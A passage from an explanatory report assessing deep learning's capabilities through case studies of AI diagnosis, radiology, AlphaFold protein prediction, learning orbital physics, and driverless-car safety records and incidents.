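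Most of the accuracy comes from the language model, though. GPT-5 with a short prompt got 78.9% of the hard cases right in the *Science* study, according to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. Adding the panel raised accuracy by about four percentage points and saved about $3,000 per case, but it made no significant difference on the emergency cases. The panel helped weaker models much more, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46% to nearly 69%. So a critic can't attribute the strong result mainly to hand-written rules around the network.

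The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage because all were generalists, who in practice would refer patients like these to specialists or discuss them with colleagues. Nori and colleagues acknowledged this about the 2025 version, in which 21 doctors averaged 20% and weren't allowed to search the internet. They asked whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital. The *Science* study didn't answer that question because it included no specialists or teams, but it does show that the system can draw on more knowledge than one generalist can look up.

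The simulation also leaves out much of what makes diagnosis difficult. A real patient may forget a symptom, describe it badly or be too ill to talk, but the Gatekeeper answers in clear clinical language. It also gives scan results in words, so the system doesn't have to spot a shadow on a lung itself. When someone orders a test that the original doctors never did, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. Doctors who checked 508 of its answers found only eight that looked problematic, so the invented results probably didn't distort the scores much. Nori and colleagues also point out that the simulation counts the price of tests but ignores pain, risk to the patient and waiting time.

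More seriously, none of the journal's patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, and the emergency patients were all ill enough for a hospital to admit them. Suppose 1,000 people see a doctor about headaches and five have a dangerous disease. A system that finds all five but wrongly suspects the disease in 5% of the others will raise about 50 false alarms. The same system would get a perfect score on a test that included only the five sick patients.

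Tests on real records avoid some of these problems. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study, also in *Science*, by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The study included 76 cases from the hospital's emergency department. An OpenAI reasoning model suggested diagnoses at three points between the patient's arrival and admission, and it matched and often beat the doctors. But the hospital had already treated these patients, so its answers didn't affect their care. The model also relied on what staff had noticed and written down.

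Microsoft plans to try MAI-DxO at the same hospital. The researchers will first test how well it can judge which patients in the emergency waiting room need care most urgently, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Patients who agree will use the system alongside their normal treatment, and the researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

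### What else radiologists do

Ángel Morales, a radiologist in San Sebastián who coordinates the AI committee of Spain's radiology society, thinks Hinton's mistake was to treat radiology as pattern recognition. In his view, AI identifies images, while radiologists combine them with symptoms and medical history, decide what matters, and take responsibility. This explains why a machine that reads one kind of scan well doesn't replace a radiologist. But the reasons people still do the other parts of the job differ from task to task.

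| Task | Automation by late 2026 | What mainly holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one kind of abnormality, such as breast cancer | Good enough to replace many second readings | Law, liability and the value of a second opinion |
| Putting urgent scans first | In use | Little, since a radiologist still reads every scan |
| Writing the report | AI drafts, a radiologist checks | Errors, and liability for them |
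| Noticing anything wrong on any scan | Unreliable on hard cases in 2025 | Ability |
| Combining the scan with the patient's history | Strong in tests on text | Lack of trials in real care |
| Deciding on further tests or treatment | Strong in simulations | Lack of trials, law and liability |
| Taking tissue samples with a needle guided by a scan | Done by people | Physical skill |
| Answering for mistakes | Done by people | Law and liability |

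Hospitals have many tools for the first few tasks. About three-quarters of the 1,400 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by early 2026 were for radiology, according to Assodigitale's *L'IA non sostituisce i radiologi, ma ne trasforma profondamente il lavoro* (2026).

Even where a program is better than a radiologist, using both may be better still. Assodigitale reports an example from Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University, who imagines a program that finds 95% of the nodules in lung scans while radiologists find 90%. If the two miss nodules independently, together they miss only 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%. If the radiologist overlooks every nodule that the program overlooks, together they still miss 5%. The real figure is probably in between. The same reasoning would justify adding a second program that makes different mistakes, so it isn't a permanent argument for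 having a human read the scans.

Radiologists disagree with Knowable Magazine's broad claim about performance. Álvaro Palazón, a radiologist in Alicante, told Xataka that on emergency X-rays of the chest and bones, AI is about as good as an ordinary radiologist or emergency doctor but worse than an expert in that area. It also tends to raise false alarms, such as flagging a nipple on a chest X-ray as a possible tumour. Palazón thinks AI currently creates more work than it saves. The Swedish trial is better evidence on workload, at least for breast screening, where AI cut the work by almost half.

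Morales makes the stronger claim that clinical judgement cannot be automated. The Microsoft study counts against this, because MAI-DxO combined symptoms, history and test results better than general doctors did. In 2025 the general models were much weaker at reading hard scans than at reasoning about written cases, though the tests differ too much for an exact comparison. If deep learning were suited to perception and little else, one would expect the opposite. Judgement in a real hospital also includes dealing with frightened patients and missing information, but anyone who says that machines can't exercise clinical judgement now needs evidence from real care.

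The law is a separate obstacle. Morales reads the European Union's AI Act as requiring effective supervision by a radiologist and barring AI from making clinical decisions on its own. But in 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit got ChestLink, a program that can report on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, certified under European medical device rules. Liability may matter as much as the law. A hospital that lets a program work alone has no radiologist to share the blame for a missed cancer, so it has a reason to keep one even if the program makes fewer mistakes.

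Radiology departments also need people to do physical work. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, report that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technologists, who position patients and operate the scanners. Hinton's forecast did not cover these jobs.

The growth in the number of radiologists has more to do with demand than with any of these obstacles. Populations are ageing and doctors are ordering more scans. If AI cuts the time each scan takes by 30% and the number of scans rises by 50%, the total work still increases by 5% (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). AI may also cause some of the extra demand. Del Cura says that AI has improved the quality of scans, so doctors ask for more of them, and that diagnostic tools have often increased the demand for radiologists' reports.

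## Predicting protein structures

Before deep learning, nobody could reliably work out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Scientists had been trying for more than 50 years when AlphaFold, a deep learning system from DeepMind, succeeded for most of the proteins in a blind test in 2020. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on the problem, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). Few people dispute that AlphaFold's predictions are good, but critics doubt that it has learned the physics that makes proteins fold, rather than just what folded proteins usually look like.

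### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding one protein's shape by experiment takes months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, wrote that experimenters had found the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins, while biologists knew billions of amino acid sequences.

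AlphaFold takes a protein's sequence and outputs the position of every atom except the hydrogens. Ordinary search software first looks through databases for the sequences of related proteins, mostly from other species, and for known structures of similar proteins. The network uses these as inputs too.

Related sequences are useful because amino acids that touch tend to evolve together. Suppose the 20th amino acid in a chain has a positive charge and the 75th a negative one. In some related proteins the 20th is negative, and in nearly all of those the 75th is positive. The two are probably neighbours in the folded protein, where two like charges would push each other apart. With only five related sequences, this pattern could be a coincidence. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy dropped substantially when there were fewer than about 30 related sequences, and that having more than 100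 added little.

They trained the network on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. They then used it to predict about 350,000 more structures, kept the ones with high confidence scores, and trained a new network on both sets. They wrote no rules for how proteins fold, but they did build some geometry into the design. For instance, the distances between any three points must be able to form a triangle, so the network repeatedly adjusts its information about each pair of amino acids using its information about the pairs that each of them forms with a third.

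In the 2020 test, entrants predicted structures that experimenters had just found but not yet published. AlphaFold's median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

### What it has changed in medicine

In 2021 only 35% of human proteins had an entry in the Protein Data Bank, and the entry often covered just a fragment, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* (Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that AlphaFold's public database now has predictions for over 214 million sequences from all kinds of organisms. Biologists can look up a likely shape in seconds and use it to plan experiments or interpret unclear microscope data. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins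 fit together with DNA and small molecules, which include most drugs.

The effect on patients is much harder to see so far. No drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. In two large trials, 61% and 52% of patients who took it improved by at least 90% within 16 weeks, compared with 5% and 4% on a placebo, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026). Its developer, Takeda, expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027. It is debatable whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug, since its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulations.

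Rentosertib, a drug for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a better example of AI drug discovery, because its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. The drug improved lung function in a trial with only 71 patients, according to Singh's *AI in drug discovery* (2026). A trial with 320 patients began in September 2026 and should run until the end of 2029, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). Other AI-discovered drugs have failed, including one for the nerve disease ALS that did not get past an early trial, according to Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026).

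It isn't clear whether drugs developed with AI succeed more often than others. City News Service cites a 2024 analysis in which 80% to 90% of them passed Phase I trials, which mainly test safety. That is well above average. In Phase II, which looks for signs that a drug works, 40% succeeded, about the same as for other drugs. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a Phase II rate of 45% for AI-focused companies and 29% for the whole industry. The two AI figures are close, so the sources differ mainly in the rates they compare them with. The numbers of drugs are also small. Among 20 drugs, the difference between 29% and 45% would be about three drugs.

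Drug developers need to know more than a protein's shape. About 12% of drug candidates eventually win approval, a rate that has hardly changed in decades, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. Many candidates fail because they don't help patients, even though they may bind to their targets as planned. The chemist and Nobel laureate Michael Levitt told a conference in Shanghai that there are good computer models of atoms and proteins, but not of patients. Some companies are trying to build models of patients. KSL reports that one, BioinvestGPT, correctly predicted the outcomes of five out of six prominent trials in advance, though someone tossing a coin would do at least that well 11% of the time.

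### Altering the binding site

A drug usually works by fitting into a pocket on a protein, called a binding site, where chemical forces hold it in place. AlphaFold 3 is very good at predicting this fit. On one benchmark, it placed 93% of small molecules within 2 ångströms of the correct position when given the pocket's location, while a traditional physics-based program managed about 60%. These figures come from *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, *Nature Communications*, 2025). To test whether such models had learned about the forces, Masters and colleagues disrupted the pocket and checked whether the predictions changed.

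Masters and colleagues' main example was CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. Eleven amino acids in the protein's binding pocket touch the ATP. They replaced all eleven in three ways and gave the altered sequences to AlphaFold 3 and three similar models. They also ran a physics simulation of each version to estimate how often the ATP would stay in place.

| Change to the pocket | ATP in place in the simulation | What the four models predicted |
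|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All put the ATP in the pocket, AlphaFold 3 almost perfectly |
| Replaced with the smallest amino acid, leaving nothing to grip the ATP | 42% | All left it in much the same position |
| Replaced with a bulky one that fills the pocket | 0% | Two left it fully inside; two shifted it, but not to a new site |
| Replaced with amino acids of contrasting size and polarity | 0% | All left it in the pocket |

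Some predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The results were similar for a second protein that none of the models had trained on, except that one model couldn't place the molecule properly even before the changes. Masters and colleagues then made the same three kinds of change to 285 proteins with known binding partners, this time testing only AlphaFold 3. For each kind of change, more than half of the molecules that AlphaFold 3 had originally placed correctly stayed where they were.

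The first kind of change is weak evidence, because the ATP stayed in the emptied pocket 42% of the time in the simulation. The other two are much stronger evidence. The models always have to place the molecule somewhere, so they can't predict that it no longer binds, but they could have moved it elsewhere on the protein. They did respond to some other changes. When the researchers added chemical groups to a sugar that made it fit its pocket less and less well, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out. Another model, Chai-1, moved it out after the first addition, even though it remained bound 81% of the time in the simulation.

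Masters and colleagues think the inputs explain much of the failure. Changing eleven amino acids in a long chain barely changes the results of a database search, so the models receive nearly the same related sequences and known structures as before, all from proteins with a working pocket.

Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, found something similar for whole proteins. They altered up to 70% of the amino acids in 200 proteins, choosing replacements likely to disrupt the structure. For proteins made of a single chain, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same overall fold with 40% of the amino acids changed. ESMFold, a deep network that doesn't use a set of related sequences, changed its predictions after far fewer changes, which fits the explanation that Masters and colleagues gave.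 But nobody made the altered proteins in a laboratory, so we don't know which of ESMFold's new shapes were right. AlphaFold 3 also mostly kept predicting the old fold for 15 proteins that experiments have shown to switch to a different one after certain changes, which is better evidence against it.

### Planetary orbits and Newton's law

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which allowed astronomers to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force,

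F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. The law also covers moons, comets and falling apples, which Kepler's ellipses alone don't. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that could predict orbits had also learned the law behind them.

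They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems it hadn't trained on.

Next they trained it a little further on a new task, predicting the force on a planet, with the correct answer for only 1% of the points on each orbit. A network that already represented something like Newton's law should need very few examples, just as a physicist would. Its predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues then repeated the exercise with the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems, and used a program that searches for a simple formula to describe the network's answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

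F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)),

which doesn't contain the distance at all.

Vafa and colleagues had given the network two correct forces from every solar system in the test, so it only had to work out how the force changed with distance. It didn't need to infer a planet's mass from the positions, which it couldn't have done because a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit. They also ran the same procedure on a simple program that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The formula search then found Newton's law in all five samples, so the method can detect the law when the predictions follow it.

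The network seems to have learned a patchwork of rules that were good enough for predicting the next position. An experiment by Vafa and colleagues with the board game Othello illustrates this. They took a network trained on lists of moves and trained it further to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one, which was all that predicting moves had required.

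They also gave three chatbots from 2025 a planet's positions and ten of the forces, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor, though the chatbots' training data certainly included Newton's law. The test covered only five solar systems.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use.

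Two positions are enough in principle, because over a short time step

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

To predict a planet's next position from only the last two, a network has to work out the acceleration, which comes from the force. For example, a planet that moves from 1.00 to 1.10 along some line would reach 1.20 with no force on it, but if the sun's pull takes off 0.02, it reaches 1.18. When Liu and colleagues limited a network to two positions, they could read the force from its internal numbers almost perfectly, so it had found Newton's solution. When they gave a network 100 positions, they could read the force less accurately, but they could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, which meant it had found Kepler's solution instead.

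This shows that a transformer can learn to represent the force. It doesn't show that one would discover Newton's law unaided, because the researchers knew the law when they chose to limit the network to two positions. Every sun in their simulations also had the same mass, which made the force easier to learn. Finding the force among a network's internal numbers is also an easier test than the one Vafa and colleagues set, which required the network to use the force for a new task.

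### Whether prediction is enough

Liu and colleagues' Kepler network predicted orbits better than their Newton network because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Many useful predictions may not require understanding the mechanism. In drug discovery, for example, *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, from October 2026, recounts that AlphaFold 2's structures had looked worse than experimental ones in tests on known drug-like molecules. But when researchers used both to search for new molecules, they found similar numbers of them, of similar quality, with either. Understanding the mechanism matters more when someone changes the protein itself, for instance to design a new enzyme or to find out what a mutation does. Masters, Feldman and their colleagues found AlphaFold 3 unreliable in such cases.

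Masters and colleagues recommend building more physics into the models, and zasocitinib suggests that combining physics with machine learning can work. But better learning may be enough without more physics. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind, reported that its new system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test with proteins and small molecules unlike those in the training data. The system also beat physics-based methods at predicting how tightly molecules bind, according to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that deep learning can only repeat known structures, although a high score on unfamiliar proteins doesn't show that the system would respond correctly to a ruined pocket.

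A third reply is that the understanding no longer has to come from AlphaFold, because general-purpose models can propose hypotheses, test them with specialised tools and revise them. Such models have already produced major proofs in mathematics, but there is less evidence for this in biology. Isomorphic Labs (2026) wrote in November that it uses AI agents that "reason over highly complex biological systems", but gave no example of a hypothesis they had proposed, and its first drugs had not yet reached human trials. Rentosertib is a more concrete example, though it came from specialised software. AI proposed that blocking a particular protein would slow a lung disease, and the trial that began in September is testing that hypothesis.

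AlphaFold is poor evidence for or against the claim that deep networks could handle the full range of tasks people do. It succeeded at one kind of problem, for which biologists had spent decades collecting training data. Its failures don't show a general limit of deep networks either. AlphaFold 3 depends heavily on related sequences because its designers gave it those sequences, and ESMFold, which is also a deep network, reacted more strongly to the same changes.

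## Driverless cars

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary business in parts of the United States. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had more than 4,000 cars and served 14 cities by September 2026, according to RTTNews' *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026). It provides over half a million trips a week. Driving is less well defined than the kind of problem AlphaFold solves, because a driver has to cope with whatever is on the road, so critics of deep learning have often used it as an example of what deep learning can't do.

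### Sensing, prediction and planning

The software in a driverless car repeats three steps many times a second: sensing, prediction and planning. Sensing turns raw signals into a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. Waymo's cars use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. They also carry maps that show every lane, kerb and traffic light. Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds, and planning chooses a path and a speed.

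Suppose a cyclist ahead of a driverless car is riding towards a parked van. The car's sensors measure her position and speed. Its prediction system might give a 90% chance that she will swing out around the van and a 10% chance that she will stop behind it. Overtaking her is safe only if she stops, so the planner slows the car down.

Deep learning took over sensing first, since image networks already recognise objects. Prediction networks train on recordings of traffic. The recordings need no labels, like a language model's training text, because they show where everyone went next. Engineers relied on hand-written rules for planning much longer, but networks now learn much of planning too, by imitating human drivers and by trial and error in simulation.

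### The argument from rare events

In *Artificial intelligence isn't very intelligent and won't be any time soon*, Velez-Ginorio describes a programmer who tells a car to stop whenever it detects a face. The car then fails to stop for someone whose face is covered. The programmer adds legs to the rule, but the car still fails to stop for a person with a covered face who is carrying groceries that hide their legs. Deep learning lets the machine find its own clues, but Velez-Ginorio argues that the machine still lacks common sense. One example is a kind of adversarial attack in which stickers in the right places on a road can make a self-driving car veer towards oncoming traffic.

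Some made-up numbers show why unusual situations are a problem even for a very large fleet. Suppose there are 100,000 kinds of unusual situation, and each occurs on average once in 100 million miles. A car meets one about every 1,000 miles. After 100 million miles, the fleet has never met about 37% of the kinds, so it meets a new one about every 2,700 miles. After a billion miles, however, hardly any new kinds are left. The argument therefore works only if there are always rarer situations still to meet. It also assumes that experience with one kind doesn't help much with another, although a network that has learned to avoid a sofa in the road may well avoid a wardrobe. People can often manage without any such experience, like Pearl's driver, who uses a map to get around a closed road.

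Developers use simulation to produce rare events more cheaply. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a traffic simulator that generates dangerous situations nobody specified in advance. In its tests, the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system, crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The simulator gave the software the exact position of everything around it, so sensing errors did not cause the crashes. The result shows that a car can drive badly even when it detects everything around it, though it is little evidence about Waymo's software.

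### How many miles would prove it safe

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a dangerous car could go a long way without one. Suppose the chance of a fatal crash is r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn).

To be 95% confident that a car's true rate is below r, we need a distance at which a car with rate r would have had only a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives

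n = ln(20) ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and found that cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 4.7 ÷ r, or 435 million miles. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so the same test for injuries would require only a few million miles without one.

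Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Google's 55 cars drove only 1.3 million miles by themselves between 2009 and 2015. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives a total of 170.7 million for December 2025, so Waymo added about 100 million miles in six months. At that pace, 8.8 billion miles would still take more than 40 years. Kalra and Paddock were also right about the order, because Waymo drove most of these miles after it had opened to the public.

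### Tempe and San Francisco

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the US, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Smart Cities Dive reports that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its label for her between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

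At about 40 miles per hour, a car covers some 330 feet in 5.6 seconds and 70 feet in 1.2 seconds. Hard braking from that speed takes roughly 80 feet, so the car detected her in plenty of time to stop but reacted too late. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* attributes the delay to the software, which stopped using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever the object's label changed. The software could therefore treat a woman walking steadily across the road as a stationary object in the next lane.

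The argument from rare events predicts failures like the unstable labels. But people wrote the software that ignored her earlier positions, and the NTSB said the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", as WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports. Uber had also disabled the car's automatic emergency braking to avoid erratic behaviour, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018). Police found that the safety driver had been watching a television show. The crash is therefore better evidence about Uber's engineering than about the limits of neural networks.

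A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 fits the sceptics' case better. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. According to the company's recall notice, the software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. A human driver who had just seen a person go under the car would know not to move it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, giving as one reason that the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in 2024.

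### School buses, dead traffic lights and roadworks

On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports these preliminary findings and records that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

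Austin's school district documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo cars, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars for a software fix. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, began reviewing the fix because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said every car had received it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March, though schools were closed for part of that time.

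In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo cars stopped at the dead lights and blocked streets, and one emergency vehicle was stuck for 40 minutes, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*. Staff had to fetch at least 63 cars. Waymo said its cars can treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm, and the power cut caused a surge of requests. Remote help that works well for one car at a time can fall short when a power cut affects hundreds at once.

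Roadworks have caused the most trouble with regulators. Waymo began offering motorway trips in November 2025, paused them in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. On 5 November, after the service had resumed, three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near San Francisco. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the next day another car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it. California's DMV then banned Waymo from the state's motorways, calling its cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo suspended motorway trips in its other cities too.

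A fleet as large as Waymo's meets school buses and roadworks all the time, so a lack of examples is unlikely to explain these failures. In each case, a sign, a light or a person temporarily changes the usual rules. That supports the sceptics' point about common sense more than their point about rare events. However, none of the incidents at school buses or on motorways described here caused an injury.

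### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes its crashes and mileage, and compares them with police records of human drivers in the same areas. Over 271.3 million driverless miles, its cars were in three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the estimated 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Waymo's table covers all crashes in which anyone was hurt, regardless of who was at fault.

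| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian hit | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist hit | 65 | 9 |
| All types | about 1,020 | about 180 |

The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, and in most of those the driverless car is probably the one in front. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined reports from all US operators and found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars hit them.

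The overall reduction in injury crashes is 82%. An earlier peer-reviewed comparison, led by Waymo researchers, found an 80% reduction after 7.1 million miles. The figure has barely changed even though the mileage has grown almost fortyfold and the service has spread to new cities. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that unfamiliar situations would make the cars less safe as they drove further.

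The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, analyzed about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. The reduction in reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the cars had 4% more of these crashes than human drivers, though the sample was small. IIHS relied on Waymo's mileage and crash reports, so its analysis isn't completely independent.

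The comparison has other weaknesses. Many human crashes never reach the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for an estimated 32% that go unreported. Without that adjustment, Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. Many of the cars are also empty, so there is nobody inside to be hurt. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are without a passenger. Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of similar human ones, and that empty cars explained about 42% of the difference. But Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, which can happen in an empty car too.

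The human drivers in the comparison include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This mix of drivers is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis, because it is what the city has on its roads now. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be a fairer test of ability, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

Waymo's figures leave out motorways, where it has had so much trouble with roadworks, and none of the cities they cover gets much snow. The cars stay on roads that Waymo has mapped, and they can ask people for help. David Zipper argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (January 2026) that the question was open. The IIHS study makes that hard to maintain for injuries on mapped city streets, but he is still right about deaths, since Waymo itself says it hasn't driven far enough to tell.

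### Tesla's cameras

Tesla uses cameras but not lidar, and one large network turns the images into driving decisions. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that people drive by sight, so a good enough network should be able to do the same. Cameras are also cheap. Critics reply that lidar measures distance directly and works in the dark, so it can catch a camera system's mistakes.

Tesla now offers driverless rides in several cities, including Austin, Dallas and Miami. The obvious way to judge the whole system would be to compare its crash rate with Waymo's, but IIHS says that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The US road safety regulator opened an investigation into Tesla's new Cybercab one day after it launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Better sensors wouldn't necessarily have prevented Waymo's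 recent failures. For example, the Waymo car in Austin had detected the school bus and stopped for it.

### Forecasts

Enthusiasts expected driverless cars much too soon. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said he hoped his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence. Musk predicted in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla's first public robotaxi rides began in 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat, and Waymo's fleet is still only about 4,000 cars.

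Some sceptics were too pessimistic. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave turning left across oncoming traffic as an example of a task computers would struggle with, because it was hard to imagine anyone finding the rules for it. They were probably right about the rules, but neural networks can learn from examples instead. Jang found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path is less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that it would be 2032 at the earliest before a driverless taxi service in a major US city let passengers choose where to get in and out, even within a limited area. Waymo was offering something very close to that in San Francisco by 2024.

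### Whether driving needs general ability

There is now strong evidence that a machine can drive as safely as people do without human common sense, at least on mapped city streets. Driverless cars have few injury crashes, even though they have needed help to recognise a school bus. A sceptic could reasonably argue that driving never required general ability, so success at it proves little. In that case, failures at driving also prove little, and critics can't keep using them as evidence that deep learning lacks general ability.

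Crash statistics mostly measure how well a driver avoids ordinary mistakes. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal US crashes and distraction in 10%. A machine that is never drunk or distracted can beat the human average without understanding unusual situations as well as people do. It can also keep its crash rate low by stopping whenever the software is unsure, even if the stopped car blocks an ambulance.

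Human assistants supply some of the judgement the cars lack, though they don't drive them by remote control. Waymo said in early 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, so the cars must handle most situations alone. A better test of the sceptics' claim would be to remove the assistants and the maps and measure how much worse the cars drove, since people can drive a rental car in an unfamiliar city without either. According to IIHS, no vehicle can yet drive itself in all conditions.

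## Robot hands, touch and unspoken skill

A computer can drive a car by sending a few signals to the steering, motor and brakes. Cooking, cleaning, nursing and much factory work need far more complicated movements, and robots are much worse at these tasks than at driving.

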